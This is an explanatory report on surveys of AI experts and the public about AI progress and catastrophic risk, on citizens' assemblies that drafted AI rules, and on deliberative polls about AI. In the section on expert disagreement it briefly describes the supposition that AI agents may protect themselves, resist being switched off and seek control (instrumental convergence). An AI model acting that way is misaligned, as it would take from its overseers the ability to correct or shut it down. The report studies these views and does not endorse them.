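AI experts disagree widely about how fast AI will advance and how likely it is to end in catastrophe, but most think the danger deserves serious attention. As a group, they expect faster progress and more benefit from AI than the American public does.

### Who counts as an expert

Pollsters have no register of AI experts from which to draw a probability sample, so researchers make their own lists. Their choice of whom to include can change the result.

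Most surveys of AI experts have started with people who publish on AI. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 replied. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) also relied mainly on conference authors, with some doctoral students and safety researchers. Conference authors know how AI models work, but many have never studied how the models might affect employment or warfare.

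*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recruited specialists in the harms of AI. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to the field, and some nominated themselves through a public form. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) looked for the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. Its panel, LEAP, combines computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers, and answers new questions about once a month.

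For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups with little in common, including the audience of a philosophy conference and the hundred most-cited authors in AI.

| Survey | Fieldwork or publication | Experts who replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 | 31% |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 | 10% |
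| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | 272 | 20% where known |
| Murphy and colleagues | From June 2025 | 339 | About 7% of those listed |

Most of the people invited did not reply, and those who did may be unusually worried about AI or unusually excited by it. Murphy and colleagues could partly check this. Twenty-eight percent of their respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 14 percent of the people on their original lists. Staff of leading AI companies were underrepresented, at 8 percent instead of 18 percent. Weighting the answers to correct for both hardly changed the results. But weighting only corrects for traits that researchers have measured, so the people who replied may still differ in outlook from otherwise similar people who didn't.

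### Forecasts of human-level AI and extinction

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents when there would be a 50% chance that a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some respondents chose dates centuries away.

They also asked how likely such machines were to lead to an existential catastrophe. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, gave an average of 24 percent. The philosophy audience gave 18 percent, the most-cited authors 8 percent, and members of a Greek AI association 6 percent. The overall average was 18 percent, but this depended heavily on who replied. Sixty-five percent of the AGI group answered, compared with 10 percent of the Greek association. Weighting each group by the number of people invited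 would have given an average of about 12 percent.

Ten years later, the AI Impacts survey asked researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. Half of the respondents said 5 percent or less, but high answers pulled up the mean. Ten people who gave the following percentages would produce exactly the same two figures:

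0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 78.

The gap between the median of 5 percent and the mean of 16.2 percent therefore shows that opinion was very unevenly spread. The lower half of the respondents averaged at most 5 percent, so the upper half must have averaged at least (16.2 − 0.5 × 5) / 0.5, or 27.4 percent. The median and the mean are both accurate summaries of how researchers rated the risk, but neither describes a view that most of them shared.

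The answers also varied with the wording of the question. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. When the question named people's inability to control AI as the cause, the median estimate rose to 10 percent. This is inconsistent, because a catastrophe with one particular cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause. Different people answered the two versions, so no respondent had to compare them. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine.

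Forecasts of when AI would overtake people were even more sensitive to how the question was asked. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the 69-year gap arises because full automation also requires businesses to deploy the technology. But the survey told respondents to consider only whether automation was feasible, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Much of the gap is probably a framing effect, caused by how the questions were asked. Sarma and colleagues add that even when the definition stays the same, framing can move the date by 10 to 15 years.

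As of early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described this 2023 survey as the most recent large-scale survey of experts. The median forecast for when AI would outperform humans at every task had moved 13 years earlier in the single year before it, so the results may not reflect what researchers believe now.

### Which risks worry specialists most

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's reasons without knowing who gave them. Anonymity makes it harder for famous members to sway the rest, and repetition lets people correct misunderstandings. The study had three rounds:

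1. In September 2025, experts rated the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They could also explain their answers.
2. In October, they saw the spread of everyone's ratings along with the anonymous explanations, and could revise their own.
3. In November, they did the same with the results of the second round.

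All the experts could also name the three risks that concerned them most. Even after this exchange of views, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was in the top three of only 26.8 percent of them. Centralisation of power followed at 23.5 percent and disinformation at 22.1 percent. If everyone had picked three risks at random, 12.5 percent would have chosen each one, about half the share that chose weapons and cyberattacks.

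A list of 24 risks will split the vote to some extent, especially when some of them overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under "weapons and cyberattacks" or under "dangerous capabilities", which 21.6 percent chose. But even if no expert chose both, the two together would come to only 48 percent, so the experts did have different priorities.

They agreed more on whether AI was dangerous at all. If governments and companies took no further measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, though the financial threshold is much lower. These figures are means, so a few very high answers can raise them, and Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed most over the likelihood of the worst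 outcomes. Each risk was also rated by people who specialise in it and may take it more seriously than others would.

The panel agreed most on who should act. For most risks, experts gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus only if more than 60 percent of experts chose the median and at least 90 percent were within one point of it on a five-point scale. Many of the ratings for developers met this standard. But experts who agree that governments are responsible for a risk may still disagree about what limits governments should impose.

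### When to build advanced AI

Field asked more directly when people should build AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents could choose never, "eventually, but not soon", soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible.

Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided, and about a third preferred rapid development. Field found little consensus between or within professions.

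He also asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. The averages for three of them show where the professions differed.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
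| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

All three professions accept the general principle in the first row, and 77 percent of the whole sample agreed with it. But 43 percent thought the risks were overstated, so some respondents must have held both views. They may think catastrophe deserves some researchers' attention but gets too much publicity.

The differences between professions are based on very few respondents. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, and those for industry respondents are multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that 7 and 14 people answered. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the study. The survey is therefore better evidence that experts hold these different views than of how common each view is within a profession.

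Field attributes the disagreement among experts to two views of AI. Some see it as a tool that has no goals of its own and that its owners can switch off, while others see it as an agent that may come to protect itself and seek control. Experts who hold one of the beliefs in either view tend to hold the others, and those who see AI as a tool tend to want AGI sooner.

One suggestion is that many sceptics don't know the research on AI safety. In a survey, 63 percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to stay switched on and gain resources. Respondents who knew the idea well were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity would account for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. It is also unclear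 which came first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

Field's own experiment counts against this explanation. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article. None changed opinions by a clear margin. If ignorance were the main cause of disagreement, a good introduction to the arguments should have had some effect, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

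### What events can settle

Murphy and colleagues designed LEAP around predictions that will turn out true or false. The panel's forecasts varied greatly, and the researchers measured how much of that came from disagreement. They combined the experts' forecasts for each question and divided the variation into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts.

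Across the questions that allowed the comparison, individual experts' uncertainty accounted for 49 percent of the variation and disagreement among experts for 51 percent. An expert's profession made almost no difference. Of 408 comparisons between professions, 7.8 percent were statistically significant, when about 5 percent would be by chance. These results are compatible with Field's, because he asked mostly about dangers and what people should do, while LEAP's comparisons concerned the pace and effects of progress.

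One of the sharpest disagreements was about mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions chosen in 2000, of which mathematicians had solved only one. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts surveyed between 18 August and 15 September 2025 estimated how likely AI was to solve one of these problems or substantially assist in doing so. Their median estimate for 2040 was 60 percent. A quarter said at least 81 percent, and another quarter said 30 percent or less.

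The answer came about a year later, on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). The agents' computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute hardly affects the forecast, which also counted solutions found with substantial help from AI.

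A common way to score forecasts of such an event is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast for 2040 | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 81% | (0.81 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 60% | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| 30% | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 |

The optimists gave AI's success 2.7 times the probability that the sceptics did, which is a reason to trust the optimists more, but not completely. A single result can't prove that the sceptics were bad forecasters, because things with a 30 percent chance do happen. The panel's forecast for 2030 is harder to defend, because the median was 20 percent and three quarters of the experts said 50 percent or less.

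The experts' written reasons show what they disagreed about. Many who gave high forecasts cited the head of Google DeepMind, who claimed in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Sceptics rarely mentioned this claim. One quoted the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who had said that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. AI has since solved Navier–Stokes, as the optimists expected, though the solution came from OpenAI, and the two sides no longer need to argue about whether AI can do mathematics of this kind.

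Experts do seem to agree more as such evidence arrives. LEAP twice asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI would most likely be "the technology of the century", like electricity, rose from 38 to 53 percent in nine months. The second survey was in April and May 2026, before the Navier–Stokes proof.

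Whether AI will cause human extinction is also a factual question, but if the pessimists are right, the evidence will come too late to use. Until then, people can only compare arguments and look at who has predicted smaller developments accurately.

What people should do with AI depends on their values as well as the facts, so no event could settle it. Two experts surprised by the Navier–Stokes proof could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about what to do next. One may want a slowdown because progress has been faster than forecast, while the other may want to go faster because the same methods might help to find cures. Sarma and colleagues make the same point with the example of a government official and a venture capitalist, who could accept the same forecasts but weigh safety against innovation differently.

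Saeri and colleagues found both factual and moral disagreement in their panel. Experts differed over who is exposed to a risk, which better data could in principle resolve. They also differed over whether companies that supply computing power share the blame for harm done with it. That disagreement was about how much responsibility a distant contributor bears, which more data would not settle.

Even a forecasting question can leave it unclear what experts believe. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each description fitted best. The average for rapid progress was 23 percent, which Murphy and colleagues reported as a 23 percent chance that it would happen. The two are different, because an expert who is certain that progress will not be rapid may still expect 23 percent of the panel to say that it was. The institute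 later changed its wording after criticism. In the discussion around *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a critic also objected that the slowest scenario was too ambitious to be a baseline, so the answers may make experts look more optimistic about progress than they were.

### Experts and the public

The best-known comparison of experts with the public comes from Pew Research Center, which in 2024 surveyed about 1,000 American experts, found through AI conferences, and more than 5,000 American adults. Seventy-three percent of the experts but only 23 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. About a tenth of each group expected AI to be good for elections. Slightly more than half of each group worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate it too much.

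Experts and the public may disagree about AI's effect on jobs partly because their own circumstances differ. AI researchers work in a field that is growing because of AI, and they may know more about how it can help them. Many other people have more reason to think about how it could harm them.

The public is more worried about AI than experts are, even though it generally expects less progress. Murphy and colleagues compared experts with 1,400 members of the public on 68 forecasts about AI's capabilities and effects. The public expected less progress than the experts did in 71 percent of the forecasts and more in 21 percent. For example, the median expert thought that AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10 percent. Many Americans nonetheless say that AI is moving too fast.

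If a random expert were compared with a random member of the public, the expert would predict faster progress about 58 percent of the time and slower progress about 42 percent, assuming they never tied. The two groups were statistically indistinguishable in only 9 percent of the forecasts, but that figure makes them sound further apart than they were, because even a small difference can be statistically significant in a large sample. LEAP's 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, were statistically indistinguishable from the experts in 69 percent of forecasts. But their gap from the experts was more than half as large as the public's, and it reached statistical significance less often partly because there were so few of them.

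LEAP's public sample consists largely of volunteers who had taken an active part in earlier research, weighted to resemble the population. In the spring of 2026, 42 percent of them expected AI to have a positive overall impact on the United States over 20 years. When Pew asked a probability sample a similar question in 2024, only 17 percent did. The experts' results were almost the same in both surveys, at 56 percent in Pew's and 57.5 percent in LEAP's. Different answer options may explain some of the gap between the two public results, but LEAP probably understates how far ordinary Americans' views are from the experts'.

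Experts and the public also differ over specific policies. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found this in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, for which they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults the same questions in May 2024. The questions were about AI with subjective experience, such as pleasure or pain. The table compares some of their results with those of Pew and LEAP.

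| View | Source | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | Pew Research Center | 73% | 23% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | Forecasting Research Institute | 73% | 49% |
| AI will make people better at difficult decisions | Forecasting Research Institute | 58% | 37% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | Forecasting Research Institute | 68% | 67% |
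| Developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience | Dreksler and colleagues | 17% | 41% |
| Governments should regulate AI with subjective experience now | Dreksler and colleagues | 41% | 66% |
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | Dreksler and colleagues | 68% | 85% |

Experts are more hopeful than the public about AI helping people think or work, but about two thirds of each group expect it to damage relationships. Since experts are otherwise much more positive, their pessimism about relationships probably doesn't come from a general dislike of AI.

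Dreksler and colleagues' results are especially useful for comparing what AI researchers and the public want, because the two groups made similar forecasts. Both thought AI with subjective experience was unlikely to exist at the time but more likely than not to exist by 2100. Their forecasts of when it would arrive did not differ significantly, yet the public was more than twice as likely as researchers to want developers never to build it. Researchers may have given more weight to the freedom to do research, or thought a ban would not work. Sixty-six percent of researchers disagreed with a government ban, while the public was divided, with 31 percent in favour and 41 percent against. Large majorities of both groups rejected the view that governments should never regulate such systems.

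## What have citizens' assemblies on AI recommended?

Governments consulted ordinary people about new technologies long before ChatGPT. From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had set up, held consensus conferences where about 15 lay people questioned experts over several days and then wrote a joint report. In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate on genetically modified crops, with hundreds of meetings that anyone could attend. Attendees were far more hostile to the crops than the general public, so the meetings could not show what the public thought.

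Organisers of assemblies on AI have mostly copied the small Danish panel and drawn its members by lot, which helps to avoid the British problem. Members have largely agreed that people should stay in charge of decisions and should be able to tell when AI is involved. But organisers have hardly asked them how fast AI should advance, or whether there are systems nobody should build.

### Belgium and Ireland

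Belgium convened a panel on AI while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024. The presidency's report, *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), contains the panel's conclusions and the organisers' account of their methods. The organisers wrote to 16,200 people, of whom 1,170 volunteered, and drew 60 of them by lot. They gave extra places to people under 25, many of whom were about to vote in their first European election. The panel met for three weekends between February and April, and only three members dropped out.

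The panel was asked a broad question about the further development of AI in Europe, its risks and opportunities, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. Members first tried out 15 AI applications, then chose their own themes. The organisers left out how the technology works because they thought the members' expertise was "social and human, not technological". They also suggested that members describe how AI might develop rather than tell anyone what to do. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, by Missions Publiques, one of the organising firms, therefore describes the result as a vision of what is desirable, not a list of recommendations.

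The panel's members grouped their demands under nine key messages. They wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, schools to teach pupils how to use it critically, and developers to account for its environmental footprint. They wanted Europe to invest more in AI, preferably through several competing companies, and to take the lead on global agreements. They objected that the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, treats deepfakes as low-risk, and asked for them to be classed as high-risk. But European negotiators had settled the text before the panel first met. In a notice, the Brussels Press Club acknowledged that some gap remained between the citizens' concerns and the law.

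On the last day, members voted on whether each message should go into the report. Nearly all of them approved every message, with a few abstentions and votes against. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because each message came with several pages of observations and ideas, and a member who disliked one of the ideas could still vote to include the message. The message on the economy ranged from monopolies to a universal basic income, and the members admitted that they had not fully developed their view of the subject.

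The members agreed on keeping a "human in the loop", but their message left open what this requires. They wrote that people should be involved throughout any decision made with AI and should have the last word. In the passage on defence, however, they accepted that a machine might make the decision, as long as people had controlled the data it used and remained responsible for the outcome. A general who let a drone choose its own targets could claim to meet the defence standard, but not the one for AI decisions as a whole.

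The members also became less worried about AI between the start and the end of the panel. Their average agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, while their trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8. They still warned of unemployment and lost pay in their text, perhaps because they had come to think that training and good policy could prevent both. The panel had no control group, which a good deliberative poll would have, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the discussions.

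That year IPPOSI, an organisation of patients' groups, scientists and companies, convened an Irish jury of 24 people on a much narrower subject, AI in health care. The Belgian panel had also discussed medicine, and its members disagreed about how much AI should do. Some thought it could make diagnoses more objective, since doctors make mistakes and may favour particular drug companies. Others thought health was too important to leave to machines. The panel settled on letting AI inform a doctor, who makes the final decision and can be held to account for it.

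### French-speaking Switzerland

In November 2025, EPFL, a federal university of technology in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva held a citizens' assembly on AI. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how they chose the members. They sent a questionnaire to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland and received 734 replies. Of the respondents, 177 offered to attend all four days, and a weighted draw picked 40 of them to match the population as closely as possible on age, sex, education and politics.

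The organisers gave the assembly no particular policy to judge. Members heard from experts and two MPs, and by the end of the first weekend they had grouped their concerns into eight clusters. On the second weekend they reduced these to five issues and split into one group per issue. Each group drafted proposals for politicians and for society at large. The whole assembly then debated the drafts and, where necessary, voted on which to keep. The organisers published no vote totals and mention no threshold for keeping a proposal, so readers can't tell which proposals had unanimous support and which only narrowly survived.

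The organisers count 20 proposals from the assembly, though the English translation lists 19. Members wanted a new federal office for AI, an independent body to audit AI systems, and a task force against cybercrime. They also proposed a tax or levy on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses, a right for artists to refuse to let AI use their work, and a national label certifying that a person made something. This label may be easier to enforce than the more common idea of labelling what AI has made, because honest creators would have a reason to apply for it, whereas forgers would avoid labelling their work as AI-made.

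Members also asked for long-term public funding for AI research, and named EPFL and Apertus, a language model that EPFL helped to develop, among the possible recipients. EPFL had organised the assembly, and a co-director of its AI centre had given the opening talk, which covered Swiss AI projects. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they did not feel manipulated. But they might have thought of other uses for the money if a different institution had briefed them.

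The assembly's priorities partly differed from those of the larger group surveyed. The EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that when respondents chose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, 68 percent chose data protection, 40 percent chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, and only about 17 percent chose preventing unemployment and supporting workers. The assembly made work one of its five issues but raised the loss of control of AI only in the preamble to its proposals, where members asked for limits on the decisions that AI systems can make by themselves.

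The members may have had different worries from the other respondents. But they also had to write proposals that Swiss politicians or society could carry out, which is much easier for retraining than for controlling models built in California. The survey is also an imperfect guide to public opinion, because nine in ten people invited did not answer it.

### Snohomish County, Washington

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has more than 870,000 residents and already uses AI for several tasks. In July 2025 its council voted 3–1 to have an assembly draft rules for the county's use of AI, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). The assembly's question was how local government should use AI, according to the organisers' own account, the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*.

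The league's deliberation programme, Civic Genius, posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services, partly to reach people with no permanent address. It then selected 40 residents and paid participants $500 each. Thirty-two came on the first day and 29 stayed until the final vote, according to Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. Publicity for a later event, New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, gives the number who deliberated as 40.

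The assembly met for three weekends in May and June 2026. A recommendation needed the support of 80 percent of members, or 24 votes if all 29 took part. *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) reported that 35 of more than 50 proposals passed. Some failed proposals had majority support, and the assembly listed these separately in its final report.

One successful proposal began as a complaint about telephone calls. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes most of the steps:

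1. On the first weekend, members saw a list of the AI tools that the county was already using. One of them, Cora, helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. People still answer the calls, but some members feared that AI would eventually replace them.
2. On the second weekend, they acted out a call to an automated emergency line. The caller was reporting a heart attack, and the machine did not grasp how serious it was.
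3. Members then wrote draft recommendations, posted them on the walls and commented on one another's with sticky notes. Hillary Moralez, a member who was deeply worried about AI, noticed that almost everyone hated AI calls.
4. On the third weekend, they edited the drafts at their tables, saw each final text on a large screen and voted anonymously by phone.

The participants recommended that the county should immediately tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system, through "plainly stated language or an obvious banner". Greene Barrett reports that the recommendation received more than 95 percent of the vote, which means at most one of the 29 voters did not support it.

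The final version was weaker than many members seem to have wanted. Someone who never wants to talk to a robot would presumably prefer the county not to use one, but the recommendation only requires the county to say when it is using one. That probably helped it pass, since members who liked AI had little reason to object. Similarly, some members wanted to stop county staff from using AI to write emails, but the recommendation that passed only requires staff to disclose it.

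A proposal that the county use AI to assist its employees, but not to replace a whole department or type of job, fell one vote short of the threshold, with 23 of 29 votes (79 percent) in favour. Jessica Rhodes, who had joined because she was "very against AI", explained that the county could not reasonably pay for an AI system and also keep every employee whose work the system did.

The one unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem. Both Moralez and a software engineer who wanted the county to make the most of AI could support this because it did not require them to agree on where AI is the best solution.

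*Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported that the council acknowledged the recommendations in July. Jared Mead, one of the council members who backed the assembly, expected to adopt as many as possible but probably not all.

### What the assemblies agreed on

The Belgian, Swiss and Snohomish assemblies worked under different governments and answered different questions, yet they returned to many of the same subjects.

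| Subject | Belgium | French-speaking Switzerland | Snohomish County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | People involved throughout and given the last word | Limits on what AI can decide alone | Final decisions always made by people |
| Disclosure | Labels on AI-generated images | A label for human work | Notice to residents dealing with AI |
| Oversight | EU checks on training data | A federal office and an independent audit body | An oversight board and regular audits |
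| Jobs | Help workers without replacing them | A levy on providers that cause lasting job losses, and retraining | Proposal against replacing whole departments narrowly failed |
| Environment | Eco-labels and penalties for wasteful uses | Public education about the effects | Ideas from a few members, in an appendix |

Disclosure is probably the easiest of these to agree on, because it takes little effort and is useful to both supporters and opponents of AI. In the Swiss survey, before anyone had deliberated, 90 percent of respondents said that AI systems should always tell users they are machines.

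Support for human control was just as broad, but the assemblies did not fully work out what it requires. Members in Snohomish recommended that people always make the final decision, and that an employee check the result by hand whenever an algorithm's output harms a resident. The second rule would hardly be needed if the county followed the first, so some members may have expected algorithms to decide routine cases.

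Members were more divided when a proposal would cost somebody money. All three assemblies wanted to protect workers, but the Snohomish vote failed because members disagreed about whether an employer may cut jobs. In Belgium, one member objected to making polluters pay for AI's environmental damage, arguing that the charge would mainly punish research and that it was hard to say whether the polluter was the user or the developer. Another asked why AI should be penalised for its energy use when other software was not.

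The rules also influenced how united each assembly appeared. An 80 percent threshold removes divisive proposals, so the 35 that passed in Snohomish were bound to look like broad agreement. The assembly's remit also excluded some proposals. Rhodes complained that facilitators kept steering members away from the environmental effects of data centres, and the facilitators replied that they had to concentrate on what the county directly controls. A few members wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the organisers eventually agreed to print them as an appendix.

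### Who took part

Only about 7 percent of those invited in Belgium volunteered, and 2.5 percent in Switzerland. University-educated people made up 44 percent of the Swiss survey's respondents and 49 percent of the volunteers, while people on the political right made up 11 percent of respondents and 7 percent of volunteers. The weighted draw then reduced the university-educated share to 37.5 percent and raised the right's share to 8 percent.

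Organisers can correct for education or politics because they have asked about them, but they can't easily correct for an interest in AI or a willingness to spend several days discussing policy with strangers. In Snohomish, 11 of the 40 people selected did not take part in the final vote. If the more sceptical or busier people were the most likely to leave, the remaining 29 were less typical than the original 40.

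A 2026 event in Edinburgh had 99 participants, more than any of these assemblies. But they were stakeholders, people with an organised or professional interest in the subject, whom mini-publics usually exclude. Agreement among stakeholders can be valuable because they may have to carry it out, but it can't show what the public thinks, and neither can the replies to an open consultation.

The choice of speakers matters too. In Snohomish they included academics, a former prime minister of Norway and the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, a company that works on government purchasing. The company later supported Greene Barrett's favourable article about the assembly. No county employees spoke, because the county executive wanted to protect the assembly's independence. Several members regretted this because they were writing rules for staff they could not question.

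### Pace and limits

The Snohomish assembly could not have said much about frontier AI, because its remit was county services and a county does not regulate the companies that build frontier models. Moralez had arrived hoping to "basically just stop everything" and concluded that this was not an option. Her votes for disclosure and audits therefore don't show whether she would support a pause on more powerful models. The Irish jury was similarly limited to health care.

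The Swiss members had more freedom. They wrote in their preamble that AI is developing very rapidly, "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". They asked politicians and institutions to act without delay, and none of their proposals would slow AI down, though an American pollster might have counted the preamble as a "too fast" answer. Their call to limit what AI systems can decide alone is closer to a red line, but they did not say which decisions they meant or who would enforce the limit.

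The Belgian panel came closest to being asked about pace, since its subject was how AI should develop in Europe. On the whole, its members wanted Europe to go faster, and they wanted more public and private money for AI. They also wanted global agreements on ethics, including basic rules for AI in war, on climate and on social justice. They recognised that such agreements might slow European development to the advantage of other powers, and asked for a balance that would preserve a rapid pace in Europe.

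This differs from the view of the American majorities who say AI is moving too fast, but Belgians and Americans were thinking about different things. The panel regarded Europe as a latecomer that depended on foreign companies, so a faster pace meant catching up. The Belgian presidency also saw AI as a way to make European industry more competitive. The panel finished in April 2024, more than two years before leading AI companies began calling for a slowdown. A panel asked today whether OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down might well answer differently.

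These assemblies are therefore good evidence that a varied group of citizens can agree on rules for using AI, but much weaker evidence that they can agree on limits to developing it. Someone who wants superintelligence banned and someone who wants it built quickly can both vote for labelling AI-generated images. To find out whether citizens could also agree on a limit to development, a convener would have to present an assembly with a proposed limit, its drawbacks and the arguments against it.

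An Irish parliamentary committee has called for a national citizens' assembly on AI, but this is still a proposal. The committee cannot convene one itself, because both houses of parliament normally set up national assemblies by resolution. The resolution also sets the assembly's subject, so parliament would decide whether the assembly could consider the pace and limits of AI development or only the use of AI in Irish schools, hospitals and offices.

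## Do people change their minds about AI when they deliberate?

People change their minds about AI when they learn about and discuss it, though the average shift is often only a few points. Those who know the least beforehand seem to change their views the most. The direction of the shift depends on what they discuss. People who examined practical uses of AI came to like it more, while people who heard the case that it could kill everyone grew more afraid of it.

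A citizens' assembly without a control group, such as Belgium's, can't show how much of a change came from the discussion. The deliberative poll can, at least in principle. James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, began developing it in the late 1980s and held the first one in Britain in 1994, according to Bzdek (2026), in *Can deliberation save democracy?*

### The deliberative poll as an experiment

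Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford has run most of the deliberative polls on AI. They usually go like this:

1. A polling firm interviews a large sample about the issue and asks who would be willing to discuss it.
2. The organisers invite some of the willing people and keep the others as a control group, who do not take part in the event.
3. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which outside advisers have checked for balance.
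4. They discuss the proposals in small groups, often of about ten, and each group agrees on questions for the experts.
5. Experts who disagree with one another answer the questions in front of everyone. Steps 4 and 5 alternate until the groups have covered the agenda.
6. Participants and the control group answer the survey again.

The effect of deliberation is the participants' change minus the control group's change:

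effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before).

In an invented example, support for letting hospitals use AI to read X-rays rises from 40 to 58 percent among participants between the start and end of the event. Over the same weeks, it rises from 42 to 48 percent in the control group, because newspapers report that such a system found a tumour doctors had missed. Participants moved by 18 points and the control group by 6, so deliberation accounts for the other 12. Subtracting the control group's change removes the effects of the news and of answering the same questions twice, but only if the two groups would have changed equally without the event.

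It also adds random error, because chance affects both groups. If a share *s* of each group switches sides between the surveys, in either direction, the margin of error for the effect is roughly

1.96 × √(*s*/*n*₁ + *s*/*n*₂),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of participants and controls. Small deliberative polls can therefore detect only large effects. For Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, the organisers compared 202 participants from across the United States with 273 controls, and 52 participants from Colorado with 67 controls. If one person in five switched sides, the margin would be about 8 points for the national sample and 16 for Colorado.

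The participants discussed proposals from Colorado's 2024 AI law, which covered algorithms used to help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. The law would have required companies to tell people before using such a system for an important decision about them, and to explain the decision afterwards (Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). The state legislature voted to repeal significant parts of the law seven months after the poll, before the law took effect (EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026).

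### Chatbots and AI agents

Meta, the owner of Facebook, sponsored a deliberative poll on chatbots in October 2023. The chatbots of that time are now outdated, but the poll was large and its organisers described it in detail. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that 1,545 people in four countries spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat their users, such as whether a chatbot should tell people that it is a bot and whether people should be allowed to use one for a romantic relationship.

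In all four countries, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose.

| Country | Before | After | Change in points | Participants | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 | 336 | 362 |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 | 402 | 236 |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 | 414 | 272 |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 | 393 | 238 |
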